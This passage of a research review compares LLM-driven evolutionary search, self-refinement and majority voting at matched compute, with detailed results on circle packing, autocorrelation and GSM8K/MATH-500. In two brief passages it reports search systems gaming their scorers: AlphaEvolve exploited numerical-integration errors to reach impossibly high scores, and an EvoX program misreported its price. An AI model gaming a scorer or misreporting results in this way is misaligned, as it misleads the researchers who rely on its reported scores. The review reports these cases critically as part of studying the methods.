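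0.3482 was not a record either. Georgiev and colleagues also had AlphaEvolve search a family of functions built from Laguerre polynomials, which other mathematicians had already used. In this search, AlphaEvolve chose the positions of double roots, where a function touches zero without changing sign. The score depends on where the last sign change falls, so choosing these positions gives more direct control over the score. The best result was 0.3216. *Positive quasimodular forms and the sign uncertainty principle* (2026) lists this result, in square-root form (0.5671), as the best known upper bound, though Georgiev and colleagues mention an unpublished bound of 0.3102.

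| Family of functions | Found by | Upper bound on C |
|---|---|---|
| Hermite, up to α₃ | Mathematicians | 0.3523 |
| Hermite, up to α₃ | AlphaEvolve | 0.3521 |
| Hermite, rescaled, up to α₇ | Both baselines and ShinkaEvolve | 0.3482 |
| Laguerre, 6 double roots | AlphaEvolve | 0.3283 |
| Laguerre, 12 double roots | AlphaEvolve | 0.3216 |

Most of the progress in the table came from changing or enlarging the family. But a larger family is harder to search, so the search method may have mattered more in the last row than in the second. Running independent sampling with 12 double roots would help test this.

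### Expert advice across 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and came to a similar conclusion. Insightful advice in the prompt almost always improved the results significantly, and AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem.

Sometimes Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve only a target. One problem asks for small Nikodym sets, which are subsets of a finite grid of q² points with a certain property involving lines. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets smaller than the whole grid by only on the order of q log q points. They then told it that sets smaller by about q^(3/2) were possible, without giving a construction. It immediately found sets with reductions of that order, and eventually matched the known result. AlphaEvolve needed more help on another problem, about difference bases. It couldn't beat the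 known bound of 2.6571 until they gave it code for a classical construction, after which it reached 2.6390.

The scoring rule mattered too. For a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch, a graded score based on distances worked better and faster than a count of touching pairs.

These are mostly observations from a large project, with few controlled comparisons. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) kept the evolutionary search the same and changed what the model had to write. Usually the model writes a complete program that finds a solution. Here it wrote three smaller functions, which create a starting solution, improve a solution and randomly disturb one. A fixed outer program then alternated between disturbing and improving, and kept any change that helped.

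They tested this on packing 11 equal hexagons into the smallest larger hexagon. With the same evolutionary settings and time limits, the usual approach reached a side length of 3.9296 and the new one reached 3.9245. The new program also worked for 12 hexagons, while the old one produced overlaps. So changing the request to the model made a difference even though the evolutionary loop stayed the same. But the fixed outer program is itself a search method (basin-hopping), so this result doesn't fully separate the effect of the formulation from the effect of search.

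### Starting programs and hints

Gideoni and colleagues also tested how much the starting information matters in circle packing, running ShinkaEvolve three times with each setup. Starting from a minimal program that places tiny circles in fixed positions, ShinkaEvolve found a packing with a score of 2.63598 every time. Its original starting program, which arranges the circles in rings, looks more helpful, but two of its three runs ended with worse packings. When they paired this program with the original prompt, which describes typical good and bad solutions, all three runs reached 2.63598. With so few runs, chance could easily explain the difference between the starting programs. If they were equally good, the minimal one would still do this much better about one time in five.

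A hint also helped independent sampling, which had reached 2.632 for $20 with the minimal prompt. When Gideoni and colleagues added a function that computes the largest possible radii for any given set of centres, 1,000 samples were enough to reach 2.63598. Finding those radii is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly, so the function reduces the search from 78 numbers (two coordinates and a radius for each of 26 circles) to 52.

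Beck and colleagues found that this kind of help isn't always necessary. They ran Hill Sampling, which repeatedly edits the best program found so far, on circle packing without the usual advice or starting program, leaving only the required function signature and the checking code. The best score stayed the same. They then removed the starting program from Erdős' minimum-overlap problem, which asks for a function that overlaps as little as possible with shifted copies of its complement. Performance fell sharply, below every other method in their main comparison.

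Beck and colleagues found this surprising, because the circle-packing prompt contained more expert knowledge. Perhaps the model already contained enough knowledge about circle packing. But they used a different model for each problem, gpt-oss-20b for circles and Mistral-Small-24B for minimum overlap, so the difference could come from the problems, the models or both.

Starting information can also point a search in the wrong direction. On the problem about sums and differences of sets, every method Beck and colleagues tried reached only about 95% of AlphaEvolve's score. The starting program searched among integers below 250, whereas the best known sets are sparse and contain numbers that may be in the millions. Beck and colleagues then removed the program, told the model that the known solution is sparse, switched to gpt-oss-20b, and changed the time limit. The score rose to 99% of AlphaEvolve's,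 but it isn't clear which change helped most.

A good starting point can come from independent sampling instead of an expert. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, found that the quality of a search's first 15 candidates helped to predict its final result. They therefore spent part of a fixed token budget on independent sampling, the simple baseline, and started the loop from the best sample. Across five tasks, this raised the final scores of ShinkaEvolve and two other systems by 2% to 21% compared with running the loop alone.

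### Thirty search setups on the same problems

If formulation and model matter most, no search setup should perform best across all models and problems. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* with more than 3.1 million proposals. They compared 30 setups on 12 combinations of four open models and three mathematical problems. Their baseline always edited the best solution found so far, much as Hill Sampling does. They then added, one at a time, the features of OpenEvolve (an open-source version of AlphaEvolve) and of TTT-Discover's tree search.

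Every setup had the same number of proposals per run for a given model and problem: 1,600 for the two small Qwen models, 320 for GPT-OSS-20B and 160 for GPT-OSS-120B. Each setup had five runs, while the baseline had 30 or 100, which showed how much its results varied by chance. Gupta and colleagues compared the best of a setup's five runs with the best of five randomly drawn baseline runs, and counted how often the setup won on at least 7 of the 12 combinations of model and problem.

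The strongest setup, which edited the incumbent 80% of the time and a random earlier program the other 20%, won 91% of these comparisons, with a p-value of 0.023. If all 30 setups were no better than the baseline and the tests were independent, there would be about a 50% chance of at least one p-value that low. After a correction for the number of tests, the p-value was 0.678, which is not statistically significant. The full OpenEvolve setup came last and won only 3% of its comparisons.

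So there is no good evidence that any of these setups is better in general, though five runs per setup could have missed a modest advantage. Because the baseline is itself a loop, the result also doesn't show whether loops beat independent sampling. Sakarvadia and colleagues, who matched token budgets, also found that the best setup changed with the task and the model.

Gupta and colleagues did find a way to use these differences. By the halfway point, a run's score was usually a good guide to its final score, so they simulated starting 12 runs with various setups and cutting them to five, then two, then one. For the same budget as five full runs, this scored 85.75% on average, compared with 84.35% for the baseline.

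Changing the model often made a much larger difference than that. On the Heilbronn triangle problem, where the goal is to place points so that no three form a very small triangle, the baseline scored 24.5% with Qwen2.5-3B and 91.3% with GPT-OSS-20B, even though the larger model made only a fifth as many proposals. But on an autocorrelation problem, all four models scored between 94% and 97%.

Georgiev and colleagues saw a similar pattern with AlphaEvolve. On an easy autocorrelation problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token, so it was the more economical way to beat the published bound. On Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. A better model may only save calls on easy problems, but on hard ones it may find results that a weaker model misses.

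These comparisons can't fully establish that the model matters most, because the answer depends on how much each factor varies. Going from a 3-billion-parameter model to a 20-billion-parameter one is a big change, while many of the 30 setups differ only in the method for choosing the next program to edit. Someone choosing between two similar leading models might find that the search setup matters more.

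### Can a system reformulate the problem itself?

A defender of self-improvement can reply that a system could also improve the problem formulation. Gideoni and colleagues accept this is possible in principle, but wrote in February 2026 that nobody had observed it in practice. In their uncertainty-inequality test, for example, the scorer accepted only a fixed list of coefficients, so no evolved program could switch to a different family of functions.

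Later that year, Michailidis, Tsouros and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency*, used a language model to reformulate constraint programming problems. In constraint programming, a person describes a problem as a set of variables and rules, and a general-purpose solver looks for values that satisfy the rules. The same problem can have many descriptions, and some are much faster to solve than others. The language model rewrote the description up to 100 times per run, and the score was the solver's running time.

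Of 240 runs on eight problems, 144 produced a description that was faster on new test cases. One problem was to choose the order of cars on an assembly line. All 29 successful runs on this problem used a table of yes-or-no variables, one for each pairing of a type of car with a place in line. This is a real change of formulation, though the model mostly used techniques that experts already knew.

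The loop wasn't essential, since independent sampling made the solver 1.99 times as fast on average, while the nine other strategies ranged from 1.55 to 2.26, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. Results varied more between problems than between strategies. Freedom to reformulate the problem may have mattered more, since a system that could only add rules to the original description made the solver just 1.02 times as fast on average, although it also used a different search procedure. *FormuEvo* (2026) applies reformulation to mixed-integer programming, another way of describing problems for a solver, by prompting a model to try different variables and equivalent constraints.

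So systems can now reformulate some problems, but in these cases people asked them to do it and decided what counted as a correct answer. Constraint programming also makes a new formulation easy to check, since a program can test its answer against the rules in the original description. Mathematical bounds can be harder to check. In an early experiment, Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose almost any function for an autocorrelation problem. It kept finding irregular functions that got impossibly high scores by exploiting errors in the numerical integration. A system that can prove its new formulation valid could avoid this. Georgiev and colleagues took a step in that direction on a different problem. AlphaEvolve found a construction, a second AI system proved a formula for its size, and a third turned the proof into a form that a computer could check.

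## What counts as the same amount of compute

Testing any of these views means giving two methods the same budget, but researchers measure budgets in different ways. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) collects the sizes of published evolutionary runs, which range from about 150 model calls for ShinkaEvolve to 204,800 candidate programs for ThetaEvolve. The ThetaEvolve run is clearly bigger, but we can't tell by how much, because one figure is in calls and the other is in programs. Comparing two counts of calls can also mislead, because one call may send a short question to a small model and another may send a long program to a large one.

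### The units in use

Researchers measure compute in at least seven units. Each leaves something out, which makes a method look better than it should if that is what the method uses most.

| Unit | What it leaves out | Methods that look better under it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | Prompt length, retries, extra calls | Evolutionary search with long prompts |
| Model calls | Length of prompts and replies | Methods that make a few long calls |
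| Generated tokens | Everything the model reads | Self-refinement, debate and other methods that reread earlier work |
| All tokens | The higher price of writing | Methods with short prompts, such as independent sampling |
| Dollars | Costs outside the bill, often the scorer's machine time | Methods that use cheap models or reuse prompts |
| Scorer evaluations | The work of writing each candidate | Methods that put a lot of computing into each candidate |
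| Wall-clock time | How many machines run at once | Methods that run in parallel, such as independent sampling |

Mirzaei counts only generated tokens, because the cost of reading a prompt depends on how a provider stores and reuses it. Mirzaei acknowledges that this favors the methods under test. In best-of-n, for example, the model reads eight full solutions before it picks one, so it reads 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for each token it writes. With majority voting, it reads only 0.22 to 0.37. When Mirzaei counted both kinds of token, best-of-n's largest deficit against voting grew from 14.1 to 16.8 percentage points.

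Wang and colleagues preferred the total of tokens read and written, partly because many providers in 2024 charged the same for both, but that has changed. *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) lists prices for ten commercial models, all of which cost four to eight times as much per token written as per token read. The difference matters for evolutionary search because it involves a lot of reading. Suppose a proposal requires reading 18,000 tokens and writing 5,000, while an independent sample requires reading 1,000 and writing 4,000. The proposal uses 4.6 times as many tokens, but if writing costs five times as much as reading, it costs only about twice as much. Matching tokens can therefore be a harsher test of evolutionary search than matching dollars.

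Neither calls nor tokens work well for comparing models of different sizes. Xing and colleagues estimate the number of arithmetic operations in each call as

2 × P × (tokens read − cached tokens + tokens written),

where P is the number of parameters in the model and cached tokens are those the system has already processed and stored. With equal numbers of calls, larger models found better solutions. With equal numbers of operations, models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters did about equally well on a problem about spreading out 16 points. The formula needs the parameter count, though, which the makers of most commercial models don't publish.

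Measuring compute in dollars also puts different models on one scale. Gideoni and colleagues gave each method $20 per mathematical problem. Their two baselines used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve could pass some of its work to cheaper Gemini models and got 25 to 40 generations for each dollar. Prices change, but researchers can record each model's input and output tokens so that anyone can recalculate the cost at new prices.

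Counting scorer evaluations makes sense when testing a candidate costs much more than writing it. Gideoni and colleagues used this unit for agent scaffolds, because testing one typically costs $1 to $10. Prompt optimizers are similar. In the GEPA searches in *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong*, over 96% of the tokens went on rollouts, which run candidate prompts on example tasks. Counting rollouts therefore captures nearly all of GEPA's work, but the price of a rollout depends on the model that runs it. Oved and colleagues compared two kinds of search with 3,593 rollouts each, in which the same strong model wrote the prompts. A search cost $3.11 when a cheap model ran the example tasks and $28.52 when a mid-priced model did. When the mid-priced model used the finished prompts, they scored 54.6% and 56.0% respectively, a gain of only 1.4 percentage points for about $25 more.

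Some scorers also use compute that token counts don't include. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the scorer out of its budget. This is reasonable when scoring takes a second, but each program in the matrix multiplication search described earlier ran for about five hours on a GPU.

Matching methods by wall-clock time favours those that can make many attempts at once. On the mathematical problems, Gideoni and colleagues' baselines finished in one to three hours and ShinkaEvolve took about ten, although each had the same $20 budget. The advantage is smaller when the hardware is fixed. In machine learning competitions, each method had 24 hours and one GPU, so parallel attempts would have had to share the GPU.

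### What one proposal costs

Papers on evolutionary search usually report the number of proposals. Oved and colleagues used the logs of 600 runs, all with gpt-5-mini, to measure how many tokens a proposal takes. The runs covered five tasks and three systems: OpenEvolve, EvoX (which also evolves its rule for choosing parent programs) and AdaEvolve (which adapts its search to recent progress). A proposal took about 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, depending on the system and the task, while an independent sample took 4,100 to 6,000.

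The systems also differed in how many tokens they used per proposal. On the Heilbronn triangle problem, AdaEvolve used about 34,100 and OpenEvolve about 18,000. If each gets 200 proposals on this problem, AdaEvolve gets 1.9 times as much compute.

An evolutionary proposal uses more tokens than a sample mostly because its prompt contains earlier programs. These accumulate during the search, so later proposals use more tokens than early ones. Retries and requests for general advice add calls, and the systems averaged 1.3 to 1.8 calls per proposal. Counting calls would capture these additions but not the longer prompts. One evolutionary call took 3.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens as one sampling call.

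Suppose an evolutionary run makes 200 proposals at 23,000 tokens each, which was OpenEvolve's average, for a total of 4.6 million tokens. That is enough for about 920 independent samples at 5,000 tokens each. If each sample has a 1 in 500 chance of solving the problem, the chance of at least one success is 33% with 200 samples and 84% with 920. A test that gives both methods 200 attempts therefore makes the baseline look much weaker than it is. In the experiments, matching tokens instead of proposals reduced evolution's advantage in 12 of 15 comparisons.

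However, the cost of a proposal relative to a sample varies by model and task. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, proposals took up to 65,000 tokens, but samples also became more than twice as long, so a proposal cost only 3.3 to 4.4 times as much as a sample. With Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenEvolve's proposals became 41% cheaper on circle packing and 9% more expensive on the Heilbronn problem. Researchers therefore have to measure the costs again for each model and task.

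The same accounting mistake can happen during a search. If two edits both raise the score by 0.03 but one uses six times as much compute, a system that looks only at scores will treat them as equally good. Zhang and colleagues calculated the effect for a search with ten directions, where every step improves the score equally but one direction uses a sixth as much compute as the others. In the worst case, a system that ignores compute gets on average no more than about 27% of the gain it could have had.

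### Reading the baseline at a method's own cost

A shared limit, such as 20 calls per question, doesn't guarantee equal budgets, because one method may use all of it and another only half. Mirzaei instead measures what each method actually used and finds out how accurate majority voting is at that cost. This requires a curve of accuracy against cost, but one pool of samples is enough to build it:

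1. Generate 16 answers to each question and record their lengths.
2. For a vote among N answers, draw N of the 16 at random, take the most common one and add up the N lengths. Repeat this 200 times and average the accuracy and the cost.
3. Do the same for votes among 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16 answers, and join the eight points with straight lines.
4. Run the other method on the same questions, measure its average cost, and read the voting curve at that cost.

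Generating new answers for each of the eight points would take 52 samples per question instead of 16.

Mirzaei tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A single sample used 297 tokens and was right 70.1% of the time. A vote among 16 samples used 4,749 tokens and was right 80.9% of the time. Self-refinement used 1,784 tokens per question, enough for six samples, so it had to beat 78.3% rather than 70.1%. Multi-agent debate used 2,539 tokens, more than 8 samples but fewer than 12, and linear interpolation between the accuracies at those two points gives a baseline of 79.2%.

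The straight lines slightly favor the methods under test, because accuracy rises quickly and then levels off, so the true curve lies a little above them. The end of the curve is also less certain than the start, because there is only one way to draw 16 answers from a pool of 16 and the last point depends on a single vote per question.

A similar curve works for program search, with the best score in place of the majority answer. Oved and colleagues generated 8,000 independent programs for each task and calculated the average best score for any number of samples. If a pool contains m scores in increasing order, s₁ to sₘ, the expected best of n samples is

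Σ sᵢ · C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(m, n), summed from i = n to m.

The fraction is the chance that sᵢ is the highest of the n scores drawn. If the pool is 1, 2 and 3, the best of two is 2 a third of the time and 3 two-thirds of the time, so the average is 2.67. Dividing a token budget by the number of tokens per sample gives n. The size of the pool limits how far the curve can extend, and in this study the limit was between 28 and 48 million tokens. That was about a fifth of what the evolutionary runs had used, so the curve doesn't show what would happen with larger budgets.

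### More runs or longer runs

Even with an agreed unit, a researcher has to decide how to divide the budget. Each iteration produces one proposal, so a budget of 8,000 proposals allows 40 runs of 200 iterations or 8 runs of 1,000. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) studied this choice with the same three systems. They made 40 runs of 200 iterations for each system and task, then used the logs to calculate the expected best score for every smaller number of runs and iterations.

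The best way to split a fixed number of proposals into runs varied. With about 800 proposals on PRISM, a task about scheduling language-model requests, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. But the choice made little practical difference on PRISM, since OpenEvolve averaged 26.240 for one full run and 26.256 for the best of 40.

The number of runs can also change which method wins. These are the scores on the Heilbronn problem, where higher is better:

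| System | Average of one run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 0.03039 | 0.03498 |
| EvoX | 0.02955 | 0.03523 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.02931 | 0.03388 |

AdaEvolve leads when each method gets one run, and EvoX leads when each gets 40. This can happen because more runs give a method more chances at an occasional high score. Suppose one method always scores 80, while another scores 70 nine times out of ten and 95 the rest of the time. The first has the better average, but the second will almost certainly have the higher top score after 40 runs each.

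The reversal is not very secure, because EvoX's lead is under 1% and depends on its single best run. The study also measured compute in proposals, and on this problem an AdaEvolve proposal used about 1.5 times as many tokens as an EvoX one. AdaEvolve may therefore have led with one run partly because it used more tokens. EvoX also rose from last place to first on Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply between cloud servers, but Oved and colleagues later found that its top program misreported its price.

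Xing and colleagues studied why runs of the same search end so differently. They ran a simple loop, which always edits the best program so far, ten times on each of three geometry problems, with 512 calls per run. On the problem of spreading out 16 points, one run settled on a poor optimization method in generation 8 and made no progress in the remaining 504 generations, so starting again would probably have been better. On the Heilbronn problem, another run kept finding small improvements until generation 470, so stopping early would have missed some of them.

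They therefore started ten runs and used the scores so far to decide which run should get the next call. With 512 calls to Qwen3-8B on the Heilbronn problem, this method averaged 0.87, on a scale where 1 matches AlphaEvolve. With the same number of calls, choosing among the ten runs at random averaged 0.72, and a single long run averaged 0.68. The 0.87 average has a standard error of 0.17, so the improvement may be much smaller than it looks, but the example shows that a loop's result can depend on how it divides its budget.

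A fair comparison should let a loop split its budget well across runs, but choosing the split after seeing the results gives the loop an advantage. For each budget in their token comparison, Oved and colleagues used the number of runs that gave evolution the best expected score. Independent sampling has no equivalent setting, so this makes evolution look slightly better than it would to someone who had to choose the number of runs in advance.

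### Search cost and cost in use

A prompt optimizer searches only once, so the cost of the search can be spread over every later query. If the search costs $10 and the prompt answers 100,000 queries, the search adds a hundredth of a cent to each. Self-refinement makes extra calls on every query, so their cost can't be spread this way.

A search can also make later queries more expensive by lengthening the prompt. In *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong*, starting prompts of 12 to 74 tokens grew to about 470 to 3,200 tokens. If a prompt grows by 1,500 tokens and each query uses it once, the extra input for 100,000 queries costs $15 with GPT-4.1 nano and $228 with Claude Sonnet 5, at the prices in that paper. The longer prompt can therefore cost far more than the $10 search. Providers often charge less for a stored prompt, and a 90% discount would reduce these amounts to $1.50 and about $23.

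Self-refinement would usually cost more. In Mirzaei's GSM8K example, it generated about 1,490 more tokens per question than a single attempt. If the commercial models generated that many extra tokens, they would add about $60 per 100,000 queries with GPT-4.1 nano and $1,130 with Claude Sonnet 5, not counting the tokens the model rereads. Majority voting has the same drawback, since it needs several attempts at every question.

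When one option costs more to find and another costs more to use, the choice depends on the number of queries. The break-even point is

N = (difference in search cost) / (difference in cost per query).

Oved and colleagues calculated the break-even point between prompts from cheap and expensive searches. On an instruction-following benchmark, the cheap search saved $14, but its prompt was longer and produced longer answers, so each query cost slightly more. After about 24,000 queries, the higher running cost cancelled the saving. On a fact-checking benchmark, the prompt from the cheap search was also cheaper to use, so there was no break-even point.

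Evolutionary search for a mathematical object, such as a packing, uses almost no compute after the search ends, because nobody needs the model again once it has found a good one. Agent scaffolds use compute both during the search and every time they run. Gideoni and colleagues note that one published scaffold search cost about $300, and the winning scaffold may then make many model calls for every question it answers.

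### Matching the comparison to the claim

To show that a loop makes better use of a model, researchers should give the loop and the baseline the same model and the same number of tokens. To show that it saves money, they should compare total costs in dollars, including the scorer and any tuning. When each scorer evaluation takes hours or needs a laboratory, the number of evaluations is a more useful measure, and a method that uses ten times the tokens to halve that number may be worthwhile. Claims about speed require wall-clock times on stated hardware.

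Claims about finished prompts and scaffolds need two comparisons. The baseline should get the same search budget, which tests whether the search was efficient. The prompt or scaffold it produces should also use about the same amount of compute per query. Otherwise, a scaffold that makes ten calls may beat one that makes a single call only because it uses more compute on each answer. An optimized scaffold should therefore be compared with a majority vote that uses as much compute per query.

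The compute counted for a discovery should include the runs that failed. FunSearch found its record on one hard problem in 4 of 140 runs, an average of one success per 35 runs. Comparing independent sampling with just one of the successful runs would give the baseline about a thirty-fifth of the compute it should have.

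## Whether revising an answer beats making another attempt

A model with budget left after its first answer can revise that answer or start again. Revising is worth the compute only if the model has useful information about what went wrong. It may have only its own assessment of the answer, or it may also have the output of a test or a tool. Some models have been trained to find and fix their own mistakes. Most of the equal-budget tests described below use models that have only their own assessment, and in those tests another attempt usually worked better.

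### Early claims and doubts

The two best-known revision methods, Self-Refine and Reflexion, appeared in 2023. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Self-Refine raised scores by 20% on average across the tasks its developers tested, but by much less on mathematical reasoning. Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, keeps written notes on failed attempts and shows them to the model when it tries again. Its developers reported a score of 91% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where GPT-4 alone had scored 80%.

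Doubts followed within months, when Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that models often did worse after correcting themselves without being told whether their first answer was right. Mirzaei notes that Huang and colleagues also traced many reported gains to loops that used the correct answer to decide when to stop. Such a loop never changes a right answer, so even random guesses would raise its score. They also found that majority voting over the same number of responses beat many self-correction methods.

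Wang and colleagues found that, at equal budgets, making each answer depend on the last one usually didn't help. Their tests usually favoured voting over Reflexion and debate, and Reflexion did worst of the three. Both Reflexion and debate could even lose accuracy as their budgets grew. The researchers also tested three methods that change the prompt. Plan-and-Solve asks for a plan before the solution, least-to-most prompting breaks the question into easier ones, and progressive-hint prompting shows the model its earlier answers as hints. Progressive-hint prompting did worst of these three. The other two don't depend on earlier attempts, so the researchers could combine them with voting. Plan-and-Solve with voting beat ordinary voting on HotpotQA, but ordinary voting won in most other cases.

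### What a revision has to achieve

A revision can fix a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after the revision is

a + (1 − a)r − ah,

so revising helps only when r/h is greater than a/(1 − a). If a model is right 20% of the time, it can spoil right answers at almost four times the rate at which it fixes wrong ones and still gain. If it is right 90% of the time, it has to fix wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones. Better models therefore need much better judgment to gain anything from revising.

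Wan and colleagues measured these changes for one round of revision on five tasks: the Game of 24, sorting words, finding checkmate in one move, and two years of AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. The table gives average accuracy in percent. In Self-Thought, their own method, the model writes an abstract description of the problem (its variables, constraints and type) before trying again.

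| Model | First answer | After Self-Refine | After Reflexion | After Self-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 25 | 23 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 36 | 34 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 73 | 70 | 72 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69 | 61 | 55 | 72 |

Self-Refine and Reflexion lowered average accuracy for three of the four models, including both reasoning models (o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1). Interpreting these results doesn't require matched compute, because the first answer alone was more accurate and used less compute.

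On the Game of 24, one round of Self-Refine fixed about a third of the wrong answers for both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. It also turned 65% of GPT-4o's right answers into wrong ones, compared with 45% of DeepSeek-R1's. Yet GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 17% to 34%, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 85% to 52%, because DeepSeek-R1 had far more right answers to lose. GPT-4o's gain may not come from correcting its first answers, since its second answer was right 35% of the time when the first had been right and 33% of the time when the first had been wrong. The results would look much the same if GPT-4o had simply solved each puzzle again with a more effective prompt.

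Self-Thought improved all four models, and Wan and colleagues report that it matched or beat majority voting on o3-mini. However, they compared three or five rounds of Self-Thought with a vote over the same number of samples. Each round takes two calls, so five rounds plus the first answer take 11 calls, while the vote takes five. A version for smaller models also gives them a problem description that GPT-4o-mini wrote. Wan and colleagues picked that description from cases in which GPT-4o-mini had successfully corrected its answer, and finding those cases requires an answer key. Self-Thought may well be a better way to revise than Self-Refine, but these comparisons don't show that it uses tokens better than voting does.

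### Thirty-six comparisons at equal cost

Mirzaei's July 2026 experiment is the most careful of these tests. It used instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, a harder benchmark of competition problems. Mirzaei ran seven methods on the two smaller models and four on the largest, which makes 36 comparisons across the two benchmarks. Each compared a method with majority voting at the number of tokens the method actually generated.

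After a correction for testing several methods on the same questions, no method was significantly better than voting. Ten results were significantly worse, and the other 26 did not differ significantly from voting. The table gives the difference in percentage points for the methods that revise or judge answers. An asterisk marks a significant result, and a dash means Mirzaei didn't run the method at that size.

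| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7* | −5.1 | −3.6* | −6.3* |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | – | – |
| Reflexion, forced to retry | −5.0 | −9.0* | −5.3* | −4.2 | −5.5* | −10.1* |
| Best-of-8, model picks | −7.7* | −8.1* | −4.9 | −14.1* | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | – | – |

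Reflexion's two positive results are misleading. The 1.5B model rated its first answer correct on all 300 questions, although about a quarter of its GSM8K answers and more than half of its MATH-500 answers were wrong. It therefore never retried, so Reflexion amounted to a single attempt plus a short, useless check. The 3B model retried on 23% of GSM8K questions and 69% of MATH-500 questions. To test what happens when the model does reflect, Mirzaei added the forced version, which always retries three times. This version lost to voting in all six settings.

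Four other differences in the full set of 36 were positive, but they aren't evidence for revision because they all came from methods that answer only once (three from an ordinary single attempt and one from Plan-and-Solve). These methods ran at temperature 0, at which the model always takes the most likely next word, while the voting samples ran at 0.7. A "vote" limited to the compute of one attempt is just one sample at the higher temperature, so these differences probably reflect temperature, chance or both.

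Self-Refine did not beat even a single attempt at temperature 0, although it used about five to six times as many tokens. Its accuracy was exactly the same in five of the six settings and 2.6 points lower in the sixth. In this experiment, then, Self-Refine produced no gain that extra compute could explain. Forced Reflexion never beat the single attempt either.

Mirzaei found ten significant results after correcting for multiple tests separately within each combination of model and benchmark. A stricter correction across all 36 comparisons leaves only two, best-of-8 with the 3B model and forced Reflexion with the 7B model, both on MATH-500. With 150 questions, the experiment could usually detect only differences of five or six points, so any one method could still have a small benefit. But Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and debate, which Mirzaei had grouped together in advance, did worse than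 voting in all 16 of their comparisons. Those comparisons share questions and voting samples, so they aren't independent. If we count each of the six settings once, methods as good as voting would have a 1 in 64 chance of producing six negative results.

Mirzaei's cap of 1,024 tokens per reply also affected the MATH-500 results, because it cut off some long solutions before they reached an answer. Methods that return a single solution lost 10% or more of their answers this way, while methods that vote over several samples lost under 1%. This probably makes voting look better than it would with a higher cap. On the 109 MATH-500 questions that every method answered at 7B, Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 points to 4.5 and was no longer significant, and best-of-8 went from 2.4 points behind voting to 2.7 points ahead. Those questions are mostly the shorter and easier ones, so neither set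 of figures is clearly right. The cap can't explain all of voting's advantage, because no method lost an answer on GSM8K, and both Self-Refine and forced Reflexion were still significantly worse than voting there with the 3B and 7B models.

### The same eight answers, judged or counted

Mirzaei's cleanest test compares the model's own pick from eight solutions with a majority vote over the same eight.

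| Model and benchmark | Model picks | Counting | Lead for counting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | 8.0 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | 11.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | 5.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | 17.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | 2.0 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | 1.3 |

Counting was significantly better in all four settings with the smaller models. At 7B the differences were not significant.

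Only the questions on which the model and the vote disagree can affect this comparison. The percentages Mirzaei reports imply that the two smaller models had 79 disagreements in which either the model or the vote was right, and the model was right in 8 of them. The 7B model had 11 and was right in 3. So the gap closed at 7B mainly because the model had begun to agree with the vote. On GSM8K, disagreements fell from 30 at 1.5B to 8 at 7B. To beat the vote, a model would have to be right in more than half of the disagreements where one of them is right, and these results show no clear progress towards that. Eleven questions are too few to say much about larger models.

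The models may also have been poor judges partly because of the prompt. It asked which solution was most likely correct and told the model to reply with only its number, so the model could not reason in writing before choosing. The 1.5B model picked the first solution about three-quarters of the time, which suggests that it was hardly comparing them. Mirzaei accepts that longer instructions, or a separate score for each solution, might work better.

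The same caution applies to the whole experiment, because Mirzaei used one prompt for each method and fixed the number of rounds in advance. All the questions were mathematical, with a single right answer, so after a critique the model could only keep its answer or risk changing it. Self-Refine was designed largely for open-ended writing, where a draft can improve in many small ways. Voting doesn't work on essays, so the practical alternative to revising might be to pick one draft at random, and revision could well beat that.

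### Mixing revision with new attempts

A revision loop can split its compute budget across several samples, revise each one and then take a vote. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, August 2026) tested this approach with eight samples and four rounds of revision. In each round the model rewrote or extended each solution, critiqued it and then corrected it.

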